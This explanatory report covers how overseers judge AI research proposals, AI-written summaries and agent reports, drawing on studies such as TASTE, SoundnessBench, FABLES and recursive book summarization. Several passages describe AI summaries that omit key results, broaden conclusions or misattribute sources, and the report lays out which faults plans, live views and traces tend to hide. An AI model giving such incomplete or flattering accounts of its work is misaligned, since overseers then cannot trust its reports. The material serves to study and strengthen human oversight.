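The evidence from new companies supports this approach less than the arithmetic does. Scott and colleagues divided the ventures in each industry into five groups by how much interest they had attracted. The three least popular groups succeeded at similar rates, and the chance of success rose only in the top two. Low interest therefore did little to identify the worst ventures, much as low suspicion after a half-second glance did little to identify healthy mammograms. The mentors' interest still predicted success among the 303 ventures whose founders worked on them full-time, but not among those that had raised money from professional investors.

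The way the service collected opinions may explain why low interest was so uninformative. On average, mentors volunteered for fewer than 5% of the ventures they read about, so not volunteering could mean many things, from serious doubts to a lack of time. The service also didn't ask mentors to report fatal flaws. They had little chance to notice any, because the service described every venture in positive terms and rarely questioned whether the technology would work.

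Overseers can do better by looking for specific defects. If the shop asked for refunds to keep working and the plan omits them, or if the plan relies on a feature that the new payment provider doesn't offer, the overseer can send it back without predicting anything. Checking the provider's documentation for the feature takes a few minutes, while discovering the problem in the finished code could mean reviewing forty files. A plan that passes these checks may still lead to bad code, but the checks keep the agent from wasting an hour, and the programmer from wasting an afternoon, on a plan that could never have worked.

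## Judging research proposals before the experiments are run

A research proposal describes a problem, a method that might solve it and the experiments that would test the method, but the reader has to imagine the results. AI systems can write hundreds of proposals for one research goal, but carrying out a single one may take a researcher months, so someone has to choose among them from the text alone. In machine learning, researchers can check such choices fairly well because many experiments need only modest resources and produce a clear score.

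### Forty-three ideas put to the test

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) made an unusually direct check of how well experts can judge research ideas before the experiments are run. In an earlier study, experts in natural language processing (AI research on language) had rated research ideas without knowing who wrote them. Some ideas came from researchers and others from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The AI system's ideas scored higher on average.

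Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning its source. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

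| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On the effectiveness scale for finished papers, a 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods in some tests, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means the method is mostly no better. Reviewers had expected the AI system's ideas to score 6.00, but the ideas ended up scoring 4.13. The score for the human ideas stayed near 4.8.

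Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished below the human ideas on all four, but that reversal is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It becomes significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether people or the AI system produce better ideas. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI system's proposals compared with the human ones, but it doesn't establish whether the human ideas were better.

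Careless execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers found both sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, and the code equally good. The researchers working on AI ideas did spend fewer hours on them (94 on average, compared with 113), which might explain a little of the drop.

Si and colleagues also calculated how well an idea's early score predicted its later one.

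| Correlation between early and late scores | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost perfectly, but apparently could not tell which ideas would be effective. An organization could have used their scores to estimate the average outcome of a batch of such projects, but not to choose among them.

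The correlations are imprecise because there were so few ideas. For the AI ideas, the 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, and the one around −0.32 includes zero. The scores are also noisy because each averages only a few reviewers' opinions, and this noise would pull any real correlation toward zero. Reviewers may therefore have had a modest ability to rank the proposals, one that this experiment was too small to detect.

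### Why the scores fell

The changes researchers made during the projects explain little of the drop. They made about three per project, all to experimental details. Six of the AI system's proposals called for people to rate the results, and the researchers substituted automated ratings to save time and money. One early reviewer had praised a plan to consult native speakers as a possible major contribution, and a later reviewer of the same project complained that nobody had checked the output by hand. But when Si and colleagues left out these six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

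The main cause they found is that early reviewers, who had no results to look at, often assumed the method would work. "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper," one wrote, before adding that the method might well be ineffective. A score based on that assumption leaves out the chance of failure. Suppose a project would deserve a 7 if its method worked and a 3 if it didn't, and the method has a 30% chance of working. The expected score is 4.2, but a reviewer who assumes success would give it a 7.

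Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked. They also raised problems that early reviewers had almost entirely missed, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, a lack of analysis and high computing requirements. Some of these problems may have been visible from the start. For example, a plan that compares a new method only with the simplest alternatives usually lists those alternatives, but the reader has to think to check them.

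This explains why scores can fall, but only partly why the AI system's scores fell further. Si and colleagues note that people were better at proposing experiments that a researcher could finish within three months. Researchers may also have some idea of what works from trying something similar, while a language model has mostly read about it, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

All the ideas were about prompting, meaning ways to word or organize the instructions given to a language model. Other kinds of research may be easier or harder to judge in advance. The AI system is also two years old, and newer models probably write better proposals. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six current models propose research based on the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad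 directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches and expected success. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The gap for AI ideas may have narrowed since 2024, but a reviewer can just as easily assume that a better model's proposal will succeed.

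### Predicting which of two ideas will win

"Excitement" is vague, and experts might do better with a precise question. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two methods would score higher on more benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing methods. The methods might be, for example, two ways of getting a language model to break its rules. Each pair came from a published paper that had tested both, so the right answer was already known.

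Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs, with five experts on each pair. They worked on topics they knew and spent about nine minutes on each judgment. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as guessing at random. The best expert on each topic, picked after the results were in, reached only 60.0%.

An AI system that Wen and colleagues had trained for the task scored 64.4% on the same pairs. It beat the majority vote by seven pairs out of 45, which could be luck. However, it also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so it clearly had some ability to predict results.

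Individual experts gave the same answer as the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more often than chance would produce. Each expert's own vote helps decide the majority, so five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. Whatever the experts agreed on didn't help them pick the winning method. Wen and colleagues found one possible shared mistake. In pairs where the more mathematically complex method had lost, the experts often picked it anyway, much as people in other experiments preferred the better-drawn toaster.

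The AI system used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, which scored about 51% before training, no better than the experts. Wen and colleagues then trained it on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and let it search for related papers. No researcher gets feedback on nearly that many comparisons, so the experts had much less chance to learn which features of a method predict success.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with 11,488 pairs of methods from public rankings. A small model they trained on such pairs chose the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without that training. A written description of a method evidently contains some information about whether it will work, even if experts can't find it in nine minutes.

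A real proposal may contain less information than the descriptions in both datasets, which came from finished papers. Researchers had usually refined the methods in those papers after seeing early results. Wen and colleagues also tried their system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for a study of AI-generated ideas. It chose correctly 63.6% of the time, which is better than guessing but still wrong in more than a third of cases.

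### Judging whether the experiments are sound

A reader can also ask whether the planned experiments could show that the method works, if it does. This should be easier to judge in advance, because it depends on the plan, not the results. For example, one weak proposal was for a new component that would supposedly improve neural networks, but the plan was to test it only on a standard set of handwritten digits and to compare generated images by eye. A reader can tell from the plan that these tests wouldn't support a general claim.

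That proposal is one of 1,099 that Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, reconstructed from papers submitted to a major machine learning conference. They used an AI system to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments and leave out the results. They judged each proposal's soundness by how sound the conference's reviewers had found the full paper. They kept only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed, and dropped those with middling scores.

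Twelve machine learning researchers then judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. Their judgments matched the criterion for 260 proposals, or 80%, based on the rates that Ho and colleagues report. Rejecting every proposal would have matched it for 64%. The researchers rejected 92% of the weak proposals but also 42% of the strong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6.

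This is much better than the experts' guesses about which method would win, although the two tasks aren't directly comparable. Ho and colleagues' set left out the middling papers, so its proposals were easier to tell apart than a typical batch would be. The researchers' judgments were also checked against the opinions of other experts, the reviewers, who had seen the results. Some of the strong proposals that the researchers rejected may have had real weaknesses that the reviewers forgave because the results were good.

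AI systems did worse than the researchers. Ho and colleagues tested 12 models on all 1,099 proposals, and on average the models approved 92% of the strong ones and 74% of the weak ones. When told to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but also only 36% of the strong ones. If we treat a weak proposal as a fault, the average rates give a d′ of about 0.75 with the original instructions and 0.5 with the strict ones. The strict instructions changed the models' threshold but didn't make them better at telling weak proposals from strong ones.

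The models noticed glaring flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 strong proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, the number GPT-5.4 approved fell from 77 to 1. It was much less sensitive to subtler problems. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so later ones may do better.

These results matter to overseers partly because an organization with hundreds of proposals may have an AI system filter them first, and the filter can favor proposals that people wouldn't. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, some of which had worked with AI. GPT-4.1 gave scores close to those of human reviewers but ranked the proposals differently. It also scored the AI-assisted proposals higher, while the human reviewers saw essentially no difference. An overseer who read only the top of GPT-4.1's list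 would see too many AI-assisted proposals and couldn't tell this from the page.

### Agreement among AI safety researchers

Some AI safety research concerns how future systems might behave, and benchmarks can't settle those questions because nobody can yet check the answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used the preferences of experienced researchers as its criterion and measured how much those researchers agreed.

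Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 safety research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also said how confident they were. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

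| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all judgments afterward. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments that researchers still felt strongly about after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

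To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. A stricter check, limited to the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%.

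Most of the rise from 53% to 77% therefore came from setting aside the harder cases. That is reasonable when building a test, but an overseer has to judge the hard cases too. The overseer could still use the result by asking two colleagues to discuss each proposal and then say how sure they are. If they remain unsure, another pair would be about as likely to disagree with them as to agree.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. Careful reading and clearer writing can fix those problems. In a further 21% they differed on what makes research valuable. In the largest group, 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations. More discussion may bring two people closer on such a question, but only an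 experiment can show who is right.

The 77% measures agreement, though Baig and colleagues call it an estimate of the researchers' accuracy. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out which was better. Even if each pair has a right answer, two researchers who agree could both be wrong. Disagreement limits average accuracy, because two researchers who disagree can't both be right. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, so their average accuracy was at most 76.5%.

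The same problem affects the scores of AI models. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, and the other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. One of the people behind the test agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

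The lowest-scoring model Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences on about 41% of pairs. With 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by ten percentage points, so the low score may be partly noise. If it isn't, the model tends to prefer the proposals that researchers like less. The model could be a poor judge of research, or the researchers could share tastes that have little to do with which projects would succeed. To find out, someone would have to carry out a sample of the proposals on which the model and the researchers disagree.

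### Questions to ask about a proposal

An overseer can reasonably judge from a proposal whether the question is clear and relevant to what the organization needs to know, and whether the plan has an obvious flaw. Some flaws take only minutes to find. One AI proposal in Si and colleagues' experiment relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Another named two real datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. The researchers who carried out these projects had to change the plans, but a reviewer could have caught both problems by looking up the datasets.

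The overseer can also check three things that early reviewers tended to overlook: which existing methods the new one will have to beat, what the experiments will cost, and who will do any rating by hand. If the proposal leaves any of these out, the overseer can send it back.

Experts have so far been poor at predicting from a proposal's text whether its method will work. An overseer can at least rate that chance separately from the project's value if it succeeds. With two numbers, such as "a 7 if it works" and "a 30% chance of working", the organization could see where reviewers are assuming success and later compare the stated chances with what happened.

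A small trial can often replace a guess about whether a proposal will work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and human experts do research when they can learn from results as they go. Each model was given a fixed problem, designed an experiment, received the results from a separate coding agent and used them to design the next experiment. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

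The eight machine learning tasks had measurable scores, so the result may not extend to safety questions that nobody can yet test. But for research of this kind, an overseer choosing among ten proposals could have an AI system run a small first experiment for each. Even a rough result would provide evidence about whether the method works, which 25 experts could not reliably judge from a description.

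## What written summaries omit and change

An overseer who has no time to read an AI system's finished work often gets a written summary instead. The overseer then depends on the summary's writer to include the results that matter, whereas a reviewer of proposals has to imagine what the results will be.

### Choosing, condensing and rewording

A writer summarizes a text by choosing what to include, condensing it and rewording it. A bad choice leaves out something important. Condensing can remove a claim's qualifications, such as which people or cases it applies to, and rewording can make a true statement false.

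Suppose an AI system tests a new fraud filter for an online shop and records five lines of results:

1. We ran both filters on 400 domestic orders from March, 50 of them fraudulent.
2. The new filter caught 45 of the 50, and the old one caught 40.
3. The new filter also blocked 70 of the 350 honest orders, compared with 14 for the old one.
4. The difference of five fraudulent orders could be due to chance.
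5. We did not test foreign orders, where most of the shop's fraud occurs.

The system then sends the shop's owner one sentence: "In a test on real orders, the new filter caught more fraud than the old one." This is true, but an owner who switches filters because of it will turn away five times as many honest customers. The new filter is worse at telling fraud from honest orders (a d′ of 2.1, versus 2.6 for the old one). It catches more fraud only because its threshold is lower.

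Most of the damage comes from leaving out the last three lines. The rest comes from condensing "domestic orders from March" to "real orders" and "45 compared with 40" to "more". A careless writer could also have claimed that the new filter cut missed fraud by more than half, which would be false because the misses fell from ten to five.

The owner could catch the false claim by comparing it with line 2. The omission is harder to catch because the sentence contains nothing about honest orders that the owner could check.

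### Recent AI summaries compared with people's

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that people still wrote better summaries than five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources included very long documents, scientific papers and texts in 24 languages. For each source, three crowdworkers ranked one human summary and five AI summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They placed the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

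The crowdworkers also rated specific qualities of the summaries from 1 to 5. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the GPT and Claude summaries on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower on coherence. This is awkward for overseers, because someone who hasn't read the source can judge a summary's coherence but not what it leaves out. Newer models may have narrowed the gap in informativeness and faithfulness.

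Many medical clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes for a clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. They found at least one confirmed failure in 31% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. In one consultation, the clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the scribes recorded it as given.

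These failure rates depend heavily on how strict the checker is. Fox and colleagues, whose company evaluates AI systems, had AI models propose possible errors and other AI reviewers try to refute them. A reviewer told to reject any error it could defensibly explain away confirmed 9% of the proposed errors in a sample. The same model confirmed 79% when given a more lenient instruction. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure.

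The 31% figure comes from the strict end of that range and is probably too low. A physician on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 failures drawn at random, and an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But the physician also reviewed nine candidates that the AI reviewers had rejected despite rating them important, and judged all nine to be real failures.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of AI summaries of patient records generally find omissions to be the most common failure. In published audits of AI scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, while Fox and colleagues found only 23%. Much of that gap may come from how errors were counted. In the pilot project *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 AI drafts and reported omissions in 18% of them. Fox and colleagues found omissions in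 15% of notes when they counted the same way.

Clinicians' own notes also have gaps. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), reports an audit of 98 notes that clinicians had written for research collections of consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and missing facts were the most common problem. In one case, "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The audit used a different standard from the one applied to the scribes, so it can't settle whether people or scribes do better, but it does show that a human-written summary is not a safe substitute for the source.

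### Conclusions that become too broad

The contusion is an example of a lost qualification. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often AI summaries of research lose such qualifications. It compared the conclusions in 4,900 summaries from ten models with those in the original abstracts and articles.

A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category ("parental warmth is protective") instead of the people in the study, used the present tense for what had happened in one sample, or recommended an action. For example, one original abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose,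 the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion to begin with. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also told the model to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
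| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Across all the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, so an overseer can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a request will work. Setting the models to produce less random text lowered those odds by 76%.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'.

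Some of these broad conclusions are harmless, so the percentages overstate how often a summary would lead someone to a bad decision. For example, changing "coffee did not cause more extra heartbeats" to "coffee does not cause more" counts as an overgeneralization by this measure, but few readers would act differently because of it. The models are also old, as testing ended in March 2025. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, but that trend may not have continued.

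### News answers and book summaries

Chatbots that answer questions about the news also condense and reword what others have written. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June and July 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

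The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. For example, an assistant might attribute a claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in less than 25%. A cited source makes an answer look checkable, but readers can't tell a wrong attribution from a right one until they open the source.

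Measuring the errors in summaries of long works takes a lot of time, because the checker has to know the whole text. So for *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had recently read new novels for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 books, and the readers checked 3,158 claims from the summaries. Each reader needed about 11 hours to check the five summaries of one book, not counting the time spent reading it.

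Claude 3 Opus, the best model, got 91% of its claims fully right, while the other models got between 69% and 78%. Its summaries contained about 23 claims each, so about two claims per summary were false, partly false or impossible to verify. Only five of all 130 summaries had no such claim. In one summary, a character's father pressed him to join the family business, but in the book the father bribed people to get his son the job he wanted. Readers had to piece together evidence from different parts of the book to refute about half of the false claims.

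The readers also complained about missing material in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. Between a third and two-thirds of each model's summaries left out key events. These models are now more than two years old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. But checking a novel's summary still takes people as long as it did then, because they read no faster.

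### What readers notice

Readers who have both the summary and the source still miss errors. In many datasets, people label each summary faithful or unfaithful, and they are supposed to choose unfaithful if even one sentence is false. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people instead call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are right.

Zhang and colleagues had five AI models judge every sentence separately in four such datasets. In two datasets, people's labels matched the average of the sentence judgments more closely than they matched the strict rule, whichever model did the judging. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models. They then looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. They rechecked 78 of the flagged sentences by hand and found that the source did not support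 61 of them.

If developers train a model on labels that rate a whole summary, the model can get the highest rating for a summary with nine good sentences and one false one. An organization could partly avoid this by asking overseers to label each sentence, or at least to identify the worst one.

Readers also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues' companion paper cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The messages contained planted errors, and the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them, whether the error was incorrect or missing information.

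Readers who have only the summary are in a weaker position, and research on medical abstracts shows how its wording can sway them. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a trial's results look better than they are, often without saying anything false. For instance, researchers may emphasize a good secondary result when a trial's main result was disappointing.

The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes a randomized experiment that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues ran in 2014. Cancer researchers read trial abstracts written with or without spin. Those who read the versions with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial, by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is small and its size uncertain, but it appeared even among specialists. Readers of the spin versions also rated the trials as less rigorous,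 so they may have sensed a weakness without discounting the claimed benefit enough.

The readers of the abstracts with spin were also more interested in reading the full article, but the article may not correct the impression the abstract gave. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 heart trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Spin appeared in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, spin usually took the form of optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging".

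An overseer who doubts a summary should therefore check the numbers, not just read a longer account by the same writer. For the fraud filter, a ten-page report by the same AI system could be as one-sided as its one-sentence summary, but the overseer could tell in a minute from the counts of blocked orders whether the summary was one-sided.

### Choosing papers by their abstracts

Readers do much better when they use an abstract to decide whether a paper is relevant. Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, start with thousands of search results. They read the titles and abstracts, discard most of the papers and open the rest.

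In *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues report a test of how many relevant studies get lost at this stage. A single reviewer missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, and two reviewers working independently missed 3%. Using one reviewer instead of two saves about 60% of the screening time.

The second reviewer helps so much because the two mostly miss different studies. If each reviewer independently missed 13.4% of studies, and a study survived whenever either kept it, a pair would miss 0.134 × 0.134, or 1.8%. The observed figure is 2.5%, so two reviewers of the same abstract evidently share few errors, unlike overseers who all trust a confident tone.

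Another project, *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, also shows the work that screening saves. Members of Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where people sort research records, screened 10,198 records after a short training course. The research team screened the same records and eventually judged 123 studies eligible.

| | Records | Eligible studies among them |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 10,198 | 123 (1.2%) |
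| Kept by the crowd | 695 | 109 (16%) |
| Discarded by the crowd | 9,503 | 14 (0.15%) |

The crowd kept 89% of the eligible studies and about 6% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 2.8. That is far better than radiologists manage at a glance. The discarded studies contained a smaller share of eligible ones than the original set did.

Abstracts suit this task because being a randomized trial of people with social anxiety is a property of the whole study, and authors normally state it in the abstract. But spin swayed specialists' judgments of whether a treatment worked. Similarly, an overseer can use one-paragraph summaries to find every AI-written report that deals with refunds, but not to tell which ones handle refunds correctly.

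These miss rates may be slightly too low. If the crowd and the research team both discarded a relevant study because of a poor abstract, nobody opened it, so it wasn't counted as a miss. Results also vary between projects. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites a review in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of the studies, with a range from none to 58%. It also cites research in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases. Missing a few studies is tolerable when many others have similar findings, but much less so when the overseer is looking for the one report of a serious failure.

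### Summaries of summaries

A summary can also help people check another summary. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI based an early experiment in scalable oversight on this idea in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They wanted to train a model to summarize novels using human ratings, but a rater would have needed more than 12 hours to read each book, so they split the task into steps small enough for a person to judge quickly.

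The procedure worked as follows:

1. A program cut the book into sections of a few hundred words, about 200 for an average book.
2. The model, a version of GPT-3, summarized each section. It also saw summaries of earlier sections, for context.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarized the result.
4. The model repeated this with the new summaries until only one remained, usually after four rounds in all.

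For training, people worked on single steps of this process. They either wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two summaries the model had written. At the higher levels, they compared the model's summary with the summaries it was based on, not with the book.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 more than 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15%. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but the model's were significantly worse on average. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

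Wu and colleagues estimate that a person needed 2.5 minutes to read a section of a book and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Reading the whole book and writing a summary took over 50 times as long as one such step. But the time saved depends on checking only some of the steps. Checking all 200 sections would take over 13 hours, longer than reading the book. A sample of steps is enough for training the model, but it will probably miss a single bad step.

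The method can also lose an important detail in the first round of summaries, and checking every higher step would not fix this. Suppose section 12 of a mystery novel mentions that the gardener has a key to the house, and the model leaves this out because it seems trivial. The key is then missing from everything the model reads in later rounds. A person who judges the next summary sees only the section summaries, finds that the new text covers them well, and rates it highly. The people who judge later summaries do the same, although the final summary cannot explain how the murderer got in.

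Small losses at each step also add up. If every round keeps 90% of the important details, each rater sees a summary that looks nearly complete, but only 66% (0.9⁴) of the details remain after four rounds. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when people who had read the whole book rated the final summaries significantly lower than raters had rated any of the individual steps.

Raters can miss false statements in the same way. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model reported this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter shows that he was asking for a dance, but a rater who saw only that passage would have had little reason to object.

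Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the original text when the lower summaries seemed confusing, but didn't try it, partly because their model could read only about 1,500 words at a time. A rater with access to the book could also trace a suspicious claim down through the levels to the passage it came from. That would help with the marriage proposal but not with the key, where nothing in the summary would make a rater suspicious.

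### Listing the facts first

Models can now summarize most books without dividing them. Kim and colleagues still divided books in a similar way for *FABLES* in 2024, but by then Claude 3 Opus could take in 180,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, more than the average length of a book in their collection. Reading a whole book at once removes many of the intermediate summaries in which a detail can disappear, but it also removes the small steps that a person could check.

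In later research, Kim and colleagues split each finished summary into separate claims and checked each claim against the book. This finds false statements but not omissions, because an event missing from the summary is not among the claims. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the source.

Fox and colleagues tested this in their companion paper. They took accurate medical notes and either removed a fact or inserted a wrong one, then had an AI system score the original and altered versions. With ordinary instructions, the system scored the altered note lower in 79% to 94% of cases when it contained an inserted error, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Chance would be 50%.

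The results improved when the AI system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Working with one note at a time, it still missed most of the omissions, flagging 37% of the notes with a missing fact and 6% of the complete ones. That is a d′ of about 1.2, compared with about 0.1 for the best of the ordinary designs. Those designs used a GPT model that had to answer without reasoning first. A Gemini model with ordinary instructions did better, so the particular setup may explain some of the weakness.

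OmitEHR, a tool from Lin and colleagues, also starts from the source. It predicts which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would have included in a summary, then shows the overseer any that the AI summary doesn't cover. A check takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents. The tool was trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before AI drafting became common, so it will probably miss whatever those clinicians habitually left out.

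Before reading a summary, an overseer can do something similar without a tool by listing what a good one would have to contain. The shop's owner might list the fraud caught, the honest orders blocked and the kinds of orders tested. The sentence about the new filter covers only the first, so the owner would know to ask for the other two.

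## Reviewing an AI agent's work from its plan, trace and final report

When an AI agent finishes a job, it usually writes a closing report. This is also a summary, but of actions instead of a text, so the overseer has no original document to compare it with. The overseer can instead check it against the finished work, the agent's proposed plan, and the trace of its steps. All of these take time to read, and each can hide some kinds of fault.

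### What a user sees before, during and after a run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how users oversee Magentic-UI, a research system for agents that operate a web browser. Before a run, the user can read and edit the agent's plan. During the run, the user can watch the browser, read a description of each action and take over the controls. The agent asks permission before doing anything irreversible. Afterward, the user gets a final answer, the list of actions, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

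Software developers use similar views. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, worked out plans with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and used shortcuts such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

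The table shows which faults each view can expose in a job such as moving the shop's billing software.

| View | Faults it can expose | Faults it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, before the run | A missing requirement, such as no mention of refunds | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan |
| Live view, during the run | A wrong action while the user is watching | Anything that happens while the user is away |
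| Trace, after the run | A guess, a failed command or a skipped test | One wrong detail among many ordinary steps |
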